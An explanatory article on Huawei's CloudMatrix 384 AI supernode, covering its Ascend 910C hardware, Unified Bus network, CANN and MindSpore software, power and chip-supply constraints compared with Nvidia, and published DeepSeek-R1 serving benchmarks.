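# Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and large-scale AI training on Ascend and MindSpore

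## How the CloudMatrix 384 and its software are built

CloudMatrix 384 is a computing system from the Chinese technology company Huawei for training and running large AI models. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose Kunpeng processors, spread over 16 racks, through a network fast enough for software to treat them as one machine. Huawei calls the Ascend chip a neural processing unit (NPU), and it serves the same purpose as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) in other systems. Huawei's cloud division launched CloudMatrix 384 in April 2025, and Huawei and some outside analysts present it as a rival to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. A software layer named CANN connects the chips to the frameworks people use to write models, mainly PyTorch and Huawei's own MindSpore.

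Huawei engineers wrote most of the public descriptions of the system's internals. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest, and some of its co-authors are from SiliconFlow, a company that runs models on the machine.

### Why one model needs many chips

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.34 terabytes. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists 128 GB of memory for a 910C, so the parameters alone need eleven chips, more than the eight in a Huawei server. Training needs much more memory, because each chip also stores intermediate results and the data used to update the parameters. Time is also a constraint. Meta needed 54 days on 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3.

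Engineers therefore split up the work, usually in several ways at once. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on network design, calculates the traffic each kind of split generates when training an in-house model. The model is a mixture-of-experts (MoE), in which each token, or fragment of text, passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts.

| Method | How it divides the work | Share of traffic (Liao and colleagues) |
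|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Splits each layer's matrices across chips, which then add up their partial results | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | Splits a long text across chips, which then collect one another's partial results | 44.08% |
| Expert parallelism | Places experts on different chips and sends each token to the ones it needs | 1.54% |
| Data parallelism | Gives copies of the model different training examples, then combines their updates | 1.34% |
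| Pipeline parallelism | Places successive layers on successive chips | 0.14% |

Tensor and sequence parallelism make up 97% of the traffic because they act inside every layer, where the chips must merge their results before the next step can start. In this analysis, tensor parallelism takes 4,992 transfers of 360 MB, while data parallelism takes 64 transfers of about 712 MB. These shares are for one model and would differ for another. Expert parallelism is more demanding than its 1.54% share suggests, because it consists of many small messages that may go from any chip to any other, and chips wait for them. Hu and colleagues put communication at 30% to 45% of total time in distributed training of language models.

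Zuo and colleagues give typical transfer speeds in an ordinary cluster as about 256 GB/s inside a server and about 25 GB/s between servers. Engineers therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism within one server and use the slow links between servers only for data and pipeline parallelism, which limits how finely they can divide a model. A supernode, which Huawei sells under the name SuperPoD, extends the fast links from eight chips to hundreds. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) describes it as a single logical machine made up of several physical ones. He says Huawei has put its effort into connecting more chips because it cannot get access to the most advanced chip manufacturing. It began research on the link this requires, UnifiedBus or Unified Bus (UB), in 2019.

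### From the Atlas 900 to the CloudMatrix 384

That same year Huawei released the Atlas 900, a conventional cluster. Huawei (2019) announced it in Shanghai on 18 September as the world's fastest AI training cluster, with "thousands" of Ascend processors, and reported that it trained the image-recognition model ResNet-50 in 59.8 seconds, ten seconds faster than the previous record. The number of chips used is less clear, but Zhao (2019), in *Huawei Launches ‘World’s Fastest AI Training Cluster’*, a report for the Chinese outlet Caixin, put it at around 1,000.

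Product data may explain both descriptions. Huawei's *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)* lists a range of 256 to 1,024 PFLOPS at the 16-bit format FP16, where one PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD*, the page for the rack that customers assembled into such clusters, lists 64 chips per rack and a maximum of 4,096. Dividing 1,024 PFLOPS by 4,096 gives a quarter of a PFLOPS per chip, and at that rate 256 PFLOPS would take about 1,000 chips. The cluster in Caixin's report was probably near the bottom of the range.

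Each server in the Atlas 900 held eight of the original Ascend 910 chips, four Kunpeng 920 processors and eight 100-gigabit Ethernet ports, according to the chip analysts TechInsights. That gave each chip 12.5 GB/s for all traffic leaving the server. This was enough for ResNet-50, which is small enough for every chip to hold a whole copy, but adding servers still brought diminishing returns. Huawei's *Unveiling Technologies of Atlas 900* cites industry experience that a cluster of 32 servers reaches at most half its theoretical speed, because the servers constantly synchronise parameters, which congests the network; losing one packet in a thousand halves the throughput. Huawei addressed this at the time with an Ethernet network that predicted congestion and rescheduled traffic before any packets dropped.

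Huawei used the word "supernode" in its marketing before it introduced the CloudMatrix 384. Huawei (2023) said its Atlas 900 SuperCluster, which it designed for models with trillions of parameters, had a "super node architecture". The SuperCluster's two-layer switching network could connect up to 2,250 servers, or 18,000 NPUs, according to Thailand4's *Huawei Connect 2023* (2023), a repost of a company release. Huawei still connected those servers with data-centre Ethernet switches.

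The Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD followed in March 2025, with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips and the first version of UB. Zhang (2025) reported for the news site Huanqiu that Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, launched CloudMatrix 384 on 10 April at a conference in Wuhu, where it was already running in the company's data centre.

Huawei has not used the names Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and CloudMatrix 384 consistently. According to Xu, the Atlas is the machine and CloudMatrix 384 is a cloud service instance that Huawei Cloud built on it. But Huawei Cloud (2025) advertised a service "built on CloudMatrix 384 supernodes", and Zuo and colleagues use the name for the hardware, including its switch chips. In practice both names refer to the same racks, which are sold as Atlas and rented as CloudMatrix. Zuo and colleagues also call the 910C chip the "Ascend 910", which was the name of the 2019 chip.

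Xu said more than 300 of the machines were in use by September 2025. A year later the number had passed 1,000, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the Ascend line, which cite a Huawei keynote. Huawei has since moved to larger supernodes with newer chips.

### The hardware, from the chip up

A 910C is a package containing two identical pieces of silicon, called dies. Each die has 24 cube cores, which multiply matrices, and 48 vector cores, which handle element-by-element operations. Each also has 64 GB of fast memory that it can read at 1.6 TB/s. The link between the dies carries up to 540 GB/s in total, about a third of that rate, so the package does not behave quite like one big chip, and Huawei's software does not treat it as one. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, a technical documentation page, counts each die as a processor, which makes 16 per server and 768 in the full system. A performance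 figure "per NPU" can therefore refer to either one die or the whole package, a difference of a factor of two.

The cores compute in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 and in the 8-bit integer format INT8. They do not natively support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses for its models.

Eight of these packages sit in a server, or node, with four Kunpeng processors and seven UB switch chips. All twelve processors connect to the on-board switches, so an NPU can reach another NPU, or the memory attached to a Kunpeng, without a Kunpeng relaying the data. The 48 nodes fill twelve compute racks, four to a rack. Another four racks hold only a second tier of switches, which connect the nodes.

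According to Xu, copper cables offer high bandwidth only over short distances and can connect two cabinets at most. The CloudMatrix 384 fills sixteen racks, so Huawei used optical links instead. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports 14 optical transceivers per chip and no copper.

### Three networks

Data can leave an NPU by two routes, and a third network serves the machine as a whole.

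The UB network makes the racks a supernode. It connects all 384 NPUs and all 192 Kunpeng processors and places their memories in one address space. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) describes how a transfer works. A vector core on the sending chip copies a block from its own memory into a small buffer, writes it from there directly into the receiving chip's memory, and updates a pointer that records how much has arrived. The receiver, which has been checking that pointer, copies the block to the location the program specified and writes back an acknowledgement. For payloads under 1 MB, the whole exchange took less than 20 microseconds with only two vector cores. A separate copying engine handles bulk transfers because it can move gigabytes at a time, though it is slower to start.

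The second network runs over Ethernet and uses RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Only the NPUs connect to it. It joins supernodes to one another and to older Ascend servers. Zuo and colleagues argue that it can be much slower than UB because the traffic between supernodes comes mainly from data and pipeline parallelism. The third, the virtual private cloud (VPC) network, links the nodes to the rest of the data centre for storage, management and outside users.

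According to Huawei's documentation, an operator can divide a job into "logical SuperPoDs" of a chosen size. A 64-processor job with a size of 32 runs as two halves that use UB internally and RDMA between them, even where the hardware could connect the halves directly over UB.

Zuo and colleagues reported that communicating across nodes over UB reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than 1 microsecond of delay. Hu and colleagues, some of whom also work at Huawei, later measured a larger penalty. Bandwidth between two NPUs fell from 170 GB/s within a node to 150 GB/s across nodes, a loss of 12%, and delay rose from 0.7 to 2.1 microseconds. Different software or transfer sizes might explain some of the discrepancy. Still, the newer figures suggest that software can't ignore where a chip sits. Hu and colleagues also found that when every chip writes to every other at once, the cores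 with slower destinations finish well after the rest.

The delay matters more for small messages than for large ones. Zuo and colleagues consider it negligible because AI workloads are mostly limited by bandwidth, which holds for transfers of hundreds of megabytes. But when Hu and colleagues tested a common method that passes data step by step around a ring of chips, the chips spent about 77% of the time waiting for each other at a message size of 64 kilobytes. Even so, UB's bandwidth of 150 GB/s is six times the 25 GB/s that Zuo and colleagues give for links between conventional servers.

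### How the wiring adds up

Zuo and colleagues describe the switches in enough detail to check the design by arithmetic.

Each node has seven switch chips with 16 uplinks each, so 7 × 16 = 112 links leave the node, and the 48 nodes together have 48 × 112 = 5,376 uplinks. The second tier consists of seven separate groups of 16 switch chips, one group for each switch chip in a node. These 7 × 16 = 112 chips have 48 ports each, which gives 112 × 48 = 5,376 ports, exactly one for each uplink.

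The first switch chip in every node connects only to the first group of second-tier chips, with one link to each of the group's 16 chips. The second switch chip connects to the second group in the same way, and so on. Each second-tier chip therefore has exactly one link to each of the 48 nodes. A message between any two nodes goes up to one second-tier chip and back down, and there are 112 such routes.

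A network is non-blocking if all its chips can send at full speed at the same time without exceeding its capacity at any point. Here, the uplinks of a node must together carry as much as its processors can send, and the second tier of switches must be able to accept all of it. Zuo and colleagues state that the uplinks meet the first requirement, and the port count confirms that the second tier meets the other. If Huawei had given each switch chip only eight uplinks to save money, the nodes could have sent only half their traffic outside at once, and programmers would again have had to keep the heaviest exchanges within a server. Some extra delay between nodes is still unavoidable, because a message between nodes passes through three switch chips, while a message within a node passes through one.

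The number 384 also follows from the wiring. A second-tier switch chip with 48 ports can connect 48 nodes, and 48 nodes of eight NPUs make 384. Smaller versions can leave ports unused. A 352-NPU machine needs the same second tier but uses 92% of it, according to Zuo and colleagues, while a 288-NPU machine fully uses a smaller one. A machine with more than 384 NPUs would need switch chips with more ports, another tier or a different layout. The present layout, called a Clos network, is expensive because it needs so many switches and optical parts. To avoid that expense, Liao and colleagues proposed UB-Mesh, which mostly uses direct cables between neighbouring chips.

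### The software, from the driver up

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) plays the same role on Ascend chips as CUDA does on Nvidia hardware. Its lowest layer is a driver that starts the chips, allocates their memory and queues their commands. The CANN runtime sits above the driver. It loads a model and runs its operators, which are individual steps such as matrix multiplication or addition. Libraries supply ready-made operators.

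One of these libraries, the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL), handles exchanges that involve a whole group of chips. For example, when tensor parallelism leaves each chip with a partial sum, HCCL adds the sums and gives every chip the total. It is the counterpart of Nvidia's NCCL.

CANN also contains a compiler, the graph engine, which treats a neural network as a graph whose nodes are operators and whose edges are the data flowing between them. It takes the whole graph, merges neighbouring operators where it can, plans memory use and produces a schedule for the chip. PyTorch by default sends operators one at a time instead. That is easier to debug and handles inputs of varying size, but the NPU sits idle whenever it finishes an operator before the CPU has sent the next. xDeepServe uses both methods. It sends operators singly while a model processes a prompt, since prompts differ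 in length and the operators take longer to run, and switches to compiled graphs while the model generates its answer, when the steps are short and nearly identical.

Developers mostly see only the top layer, a framework such as PyTorch or MindSpore. PyTorch reaches CANN through an adapter called torch_npu, and another component, TorchAir, lets it use compiled graphs. MindSpore works with CANN directly, and Huawei develops both. Zuo and colleagues give "potentially superior performance" as the reason to choose MindSpore. The MindSpore project also includes HyperParallel, a tool for distributing training across supernodes. Customers who rent CloudMatrix 384 get one more layer, a set of Huawei Cloud programs that assign nodes to jobs, manage the networks and run users' software in containers.

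The changes needed to move a model from CUDA depend on how much of its code works below the level of PyTorch. If the model uses only standard PyTorch operations, its definition can stay the same. The developer installs CANN and torch_npu, directs the program to NPU devices instead of CUDA devices, and selects HCCL instead of NCCL for jobs that span several chips. Zuo and colleagues mention migration tools for this and call porting "almost friction-free".

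That description fits the easy case, but many fast models also rely on kernels, small CUDA programs written for one particular operation, which do not run on Ascend chips. The developer has to find an equivalent in CANN's operator library or write one in Ascend C, Huawei's language for writing operators. Huawei (2023) said that an upgrade to Ascend C had cut the work on one fused operator, which combines several steps, from two person-months to two person-weeks. Developers must also convert code that computes in FP8 to BF16 or INT8. If they move to MindSpore, they have to rewrite the model for that framework.

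Huawei's own engineers have also had to do a lot of work to make programs run fast, beyond getting them to run at all. The xDeepServe team wrote its own communication library. Zuo and colleagues wrote special operators for expert parallelism that write directly into other chips' memory and reserve about 645 MB on every die. Hu and colleagues built a replacement for HCCL because its usual path copies data through intermediate buffers, and this overhead becomes noticeable when the network is as fast as UB. Outside developers had less to work with, since much of CANN was closed. Xu said that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek's release, and that in response Huawei would publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, but would open only the interfaces for the compiler and the virtual instruction set.

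## Specifications, power and chip supply compared with Nvidia

The claim that CloudMatrix 384 rivals Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is based largely on a comparison from April 2025. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's system at 300 PFLOPS of dense BF16 compute, "almost double" the Nvidia rack's, with 3.6 times the memory, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 4.1 times the power consumption. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on the same analysis, lists the figures for each chip and system.

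| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | System ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 1 | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Dense BF16, PFLOPS | 0.78 | 2.5 | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 192 GB | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.2 | 8 | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power, kW | – | – | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

One Ascend has 31% of the speed of one Nvidia GPU, but Huawei uses 5.3 times as many, so its system has about 1.7 times the compute (5.3 × 0.31). It uses 4.1 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Other estimates of that last ratio are 2.3, based on the power figures in the table, and 2.6, implied by the subtitle of the original article.

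The compute figures are theoretical peaks, calculated by assuming that every arithmetic unit is always busy. Real programs spend much of their time waiting for memory or for other chips, and how long they wait depends largely on the software.

Comparing the systems in BF16 also favours Huawei, because the 910C lacks native FP8 support and gains no speed from that format. The research group Epoch AI lists Nvidia's older H100 at 0.99 PFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.98 for FP8. If the GB200 gains as much from FP8, the NVL72 would reach 360 PFLOPS and overtake CloudMatrix 384. CloudMatrix 384 does have more memory bandwidth per unit of compute, which should help it with memory-limited work such as generating text.

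### What the optical links cost

Huawei needs about 231 chips to match the NVL72's 180 PFLOPS. At 32 chips per rack, they fill more than seven racks, but copper cables can connect only two. Because its chips are weaker, Huawei has to use optical links and transceivers, the plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back.

Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers of 400 Gb/s each, or 18 per chip, but give 14 per chip in their subtitle. The two numbers probably cover different networks. According to Tom's Hardware, each Ascend has 2,800 Gb/s of scale-up bandwidth, which fills seven transceivers. Each link needs a transceiver at both ends, which makes 14 per chip and 5,376 in all. The remaining 1,536 would then belong to the slower network between supernodes. This also agrees with Huawei's wiring. The servers have 5,376 uplinks, and dividing the total bandwidth among them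 gives 200 Gb/s each, so one transceiver can carry two uplinks.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar design, a system of 256 H100 GPUs known as "Ranger", with optical links and two tiers of switches. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia never put it into production because the transceivers and the second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia's NVL72 instead keeps its GPUs in one rack and connects them with copper.

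Lockwood lists the CloudMatrix 384 at $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per Ascend chip, including each chip's share of the processors, switches and optics.

### Does the extra power matter?

Patel and colleagues call the power deficit "relevant but not a limiting factor in China". They say China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid since 2011, so chips are scarcer than electricity. Tom's Hardware adds that the average power price fell from $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $56 in some regions in 2025, and that Chinese companies cannot buy the GB200 NVL72 anyway.

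A rough calculation supports them. Running all year at 559 kW, a CloudMatrix 384 uses about 4,900 megawatt-hours, which cost $274,000 at the lower price. Electricity for Nvidia hardware with the same peak compute would cost about $119,000. The difference of $155,000 a year is under 2% of the system's purchase price, though cooling would increase the difference. A thousand such systems would use about 4.9 terawatt-hours a year. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites projections of 400 to 600 terawatt-hours for all of China's data centres by 2030, so the thousand systems would account for around 1%.

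Several Chinese technology groups complained to regulators about the cost of running domestic chips, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. The Turkish outlet Harici cites experts who say current Chinese chips need 30% to 50% more electricity per token than Nvidia's H20. That gap is much smaller than the one calculated above for the B200, partly because the H20 is a far weaker chip and partly because the experts counted tokens instead of peak operations.

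A later article by Tom's Hardware blames the rising costs on Huawei's method of clustering weaker chips, which makes them less efficient. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) argues that higher consumption is fine when the government pays, and that cheap energy spares Huawei engineering problems that Nvidia has to solve. It expects construction to accelerate once China resolves its chip supply problems. The complaints are about electricity bills and are not evidence that data centres have run short of power. Somebody still has to pay for that power, but chip supply looks like the tighter limit.

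### How many systems the chip supply allows

A 910C needs two compute dies and, beside them, eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to both. They also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so chips from SMIC, the main domestic manufacturer, are less dense and more prone to defects than those from TSMC in Taiwan.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got around the controls by using another company to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers, which yielded 2.9 million dies. Patel was more cautious in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, calling the purchases alleged and saying he had not been able to validate them personally. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimates about three million dies, according to the hardware site 3DTested. The April article repeats a rumour, which it describes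 as unverified, that Huawei still receives TSMC wafers through a different intermediary.

TechInsights examined a 910C and found TSMC dies and older memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. This is physical evidence of where the parts came from, but not of how many there were. Both Korean companies replied that they had stopped selling to Huawei after the US controls of 2020, which is compatible with the finding if the memory passed through other buyers.

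*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that China stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign memory, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of new US memory controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline. At eight stacks per chip, the stockpile is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

The estimates translate into full CloudMatrix 384 systems as follows.

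| Estimate | 910C chips | 384-chip systems |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies left after making 800,000 of the older 910B (Patel and colleagues, April 2025) | 1,050,000 | 2,700 |
| Foreign memory stockpile (Patel and colleagues, September 2025) | 1,600,000 | 4,200 |
| Production in 2025 (Patel and colleagues, September 2025) | 653,000 | 1,700 |
| Huawei's target for 2026 (Particle.news, from Bloomberg) | 600,000 | 1,560 |
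| Production in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 430,000 | 1,120 |

The rows cannot be added together, because each chip needs both dies and memory. They are also upper limits, because Huawei puts 910Cs into smaller machines too.

By September 2025, memory was limiting Huawei's chip production. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. For 2026, they expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million with unlimited memory. They took this as evidence that export controls worked and argued for tightening them.

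Their forecast of a fall in total Ascend production looks wrong, because Huawei found a way to use less HBM. They had mentioned slower types of memory but considered them unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei has since designed the Ascend 950PR for the first stage of answering a prompt, where memory speed matters less, and Epoch AI thinks this chip probably uses slower memory. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and 750,000 of them to be 950PRs. The 430,000 910Cs in its estimate depend on what remains of the Korean stockpile and on smuggled memory, and Epoch describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If that is right, Huawei will soon be unable to build many more CloudMatrix 384s.

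Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, the share is at most 6%. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Deployments by late 2026

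Huawei's deployment counts are consistent with these supply estimates. The total rose from 300 systems in September 2025 to 1,000 a year later. It had passed 750 by the summer of 2026, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168.

The last 250 supernodes took about two months, and the 450 before them took about ten. Deliveries may have accelerated, or Huawei may have changed what it counts. *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026), a report from Huawei's annual conference, gives the latest figure for 910C supernodes. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the same figure for Ascend supernodes in general.

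A thousand full systems would contain 384,000 chips, with a combined peak performance equal to about 300,000 H100s. That is a little over 1% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

Within China, Huawei's position is much stronger. Its chairman Eric Xu said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, Liang (2026) reported for the trade publication Digitimes that the 910C had sold out by August 2026, although domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei cannot meet domestic demand and is limiting supplies abroad, according to a Reuters report relayed by Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026).

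### The Atlas 950, the Atlas 960E and Nvidia's Rubin

Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, uses the Ascend 950DT. Xu announced it in September 2025 with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. The machine Huawei exhibited in summer 2026 had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets. 陶 describes it as expandable to 8,192 chips, but Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* gives 1,024 as the maximum. Huawei Cloud also chose 1,024 chips for its rental service, scheduled to open in China on 30 September and elsewhere on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

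Huawei advertises the newer systems by their FP8 and FP4 performance. These formats use fewer bits per number than BF16, so a chip can do more operations per second with them, and the totals are not comparable with BF16 figures. The table shows peak PFLOPS in each format. The Atlas 950 row is calculated from Huawei's figures for one cabinet.

| System | Chips | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
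| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | No native support | No native support |
| Atlas 950 | 1,024 | 498 | 941 | 1,826 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | Not stated | 8,000 | 16,000 |

The Atlas 950 has 2.8 times the BF16 compute of the GB200 NVL72, with 14 times as many chips. Comparing the Atlas 950's FP8 total with the NVL72's 180 PFLOPS at BF16 overstates the lead as more than five times.

The table also shows that the new chip is slower than the old one at BF16, with 0.49 PFLOPS against 0.78. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank the two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because SMIC can make small dies with fewer defects. Huawei says a cabinet of 64 chips uses about 100 kW. That is 3.2 kW per PFLOPS of BF16, compared with 1.9 for CloudMatrix 384 and 0.8 for the GB200 NVL72. The 100 kW may be a maximum, and the chip performs better in the formats Huawei designed it for.

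Xu compared the Atlas 950 with Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell. He said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as the NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. But NVL144 was Nvidia's name for a rack of 72 GPUs with two dies each, so Xu was counting Nvidia's dies against Huawei's packages. If packages are counted for both, the Atlas 950 has 114 times as many chips, and one Rubin GPU has the computing power of about 17 Ascends. Xu's figures are also for the full 8,192-chip system. The 1,024-chip version has an eighth of that computing power, or about 84% of a single Rubin rack's.

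CloudMatrix 384 lets all its chips communicate at full speed at once, but Epoch AI says Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips. Distant chips have to share links that may become congested, so the bandwidth Huawei quotes per chip is how fast each chip can send data into the network, and the rate at which data reaches a distant chip may be lower. Epoch adds that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the 8,192-chip system would perform.

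Huawei has changed its plans for the generation after that. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 960 with up to 15,488 chips for late 2027. In September 2026 Huawei presented the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips. According to 黄, it expects to release the first version of the chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter.

The main new feature of the Atlas 960E is near-packaged optics, which convert signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), which carries Huawei's press release, says 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional transceivers and save more than 550 kW, nearly the consumption of an entire CloudMatrix 384. 黄 reports that Huawei also simulated a cluster of 100,000 chips and found that supernodes of about 4,000 chips gave 2.75 times the utilisation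 of eight-chip servers. Because the baseline is eight-chip servers, the result is of little use for comparison with Nvidia, whose racks already connect 72 GPUs.

Epoch AI puts the release of Nvidia's Rubin rack in the second half of 2026. The rack still has 72 GPUs and copper links, but each GPU can send 1.8 TB/s to the others, double the Blackwell figure, and Nvidia claims 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*, an Nvidia announcement by Boyle, promises up to a tenfold reduction in the cost of generating tokens. Nvidia also plans to return to optical links between racks for a 576-GPU system based on the later Rubin Ultra, though Epoch cites reports that the system has been delayed to 2028.

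## Measured tests of serving and training software

In June 2025, Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and SiliconFlow ran the most detailed public test of CloudMatrix 384. They ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which has the same 671-billion-parameter design as DeepSeek-V3, on 256 of a system's 384 NPUs. They wrote the serving software, CloudMatrix-Infer, for the test.

### Prefill, decode and one expert per die

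A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. During decode, it generates the answer, normally one token at a time, and reads the cache at every step. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs.

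Zuo and colleagues assigned 96 NPUs to prefill, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 to decode. They pooled the memory attached to the Kunpeng processors into a shared KV-cache store that any NPU could read. When 90% of a prompt's tokens were already in the store, prefill ran 2.28 times as fast as without the store. Reading the store over the Unified Bus instead of the ordinary data-centre network improved prefill throughput by up to 1.52 times.

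Each MoE layer of DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, and it sends every token to the shared expert and eight of the routed ones. The 160 decode NPUs contain 320 dies, and each die held one expert. Together they held the 256 routed experts, 32 copies of the shared expert and 32 duplicates to relieve the busiest experts. A die with several experts has to run them one after another, so one expert per die shortens each step.

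This arrangement adds communication between dies. In every layer, each die must send its tokens to experts that may be on any of the 320 dies (dispatch), then collect the results (combine) before the next layer can start. On an ordinary cluster, most of those messages would cross the slow links between servers. DeepSeek's own service spread decode over 144 Nvidia H800 GPUs, with three experts on each.

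With 256 dies, dispatch took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix 384, compared with 194 on H800s connected by RDMA. Combine took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. Zuo and colleagues also tried splitting each batch in two so that one half could compute while the other communicated. This raised decode throughput by only 6% to 9%, compared with the 35% that the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, reported on Nvidia's H100, probably because the dies spent less time waiting on Huawei's network. The network was still less efficient at larger scale, with each die's dispatch bandwidth falling from 71 GB/s with 8 dies to 54 GB/s with 256.

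### Results per chip

Zuo and colleagues used SGLang's published H100 results for their main comparison. The SGLang team had described its test on 96 H100s a month earlier in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The table gives tokens per second per chip, then that figure divided by the chip's peak compute in TFLOPS (thousandths of a PFLOPS).

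| Phase | 910C | H100 | 910C per TFLOPS | H100 per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 5,655 | 6,288 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Prefill, projected for perfectly balanced experts | 6,688 | 7,417 | 4.45 | 3.75 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1.29 | 1.10 |

The H100 was 11% faster in prefill and 12% faster in decode. The prefill figure of 6,688 in the paper's abstract is a projection that assumes every expert gets the same amount of work. The same assumption raises the H100's figure to 7,417. With real prompts, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the remaining dies wait for the busiest one.

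Dividing throughput by peak compute reverses the order. The ratios imply peaks of about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C and 1,980 for the H100, which are their 8-bit rates. In decode, the result is about 1.29 for the 910C (1,943 ÷ 1,500) and 1.10 for the H100 (2,172 ÷ 1,980), a 17% lead for Huawei. Zuo and colleagues conclude that their software uses the chip well.

That is a reasonable conclusion for prefill, where compute is the main constraint. In decode, a chip can score well on this measure by having little compute relative to its memory bandwidth. The H100 has 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, close to the 910C's 3.2, and dividing by bandwidth instead of compute puts the H100 ahead again by about 7%. Separate tests of the attention step, which reads the KV cache, also found little difference. Huawei's version used 84.1% of the available memory bandwidth on an Ascend die, and DeepSeek's used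 89.6% on an H800.

### How far to trust the serving comparison

Zuo and colleagues took the Nvidia figures from other teams' publications instead of running SGLang themselves, so the settings differ. SGLang handled 128 requests at a time per GPU and took about 55.6 milliseconds per token, while CloudMatrix-Infer handled 96 per NPU and took 49.4. Larger batches raise total throughput but make each user wait longer, so SGLang's larger batch favours the H100 on throughput. The H100's lead would probably shrink if both systems had to meet a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. On the Ascend side, throughput fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second when the team tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds.

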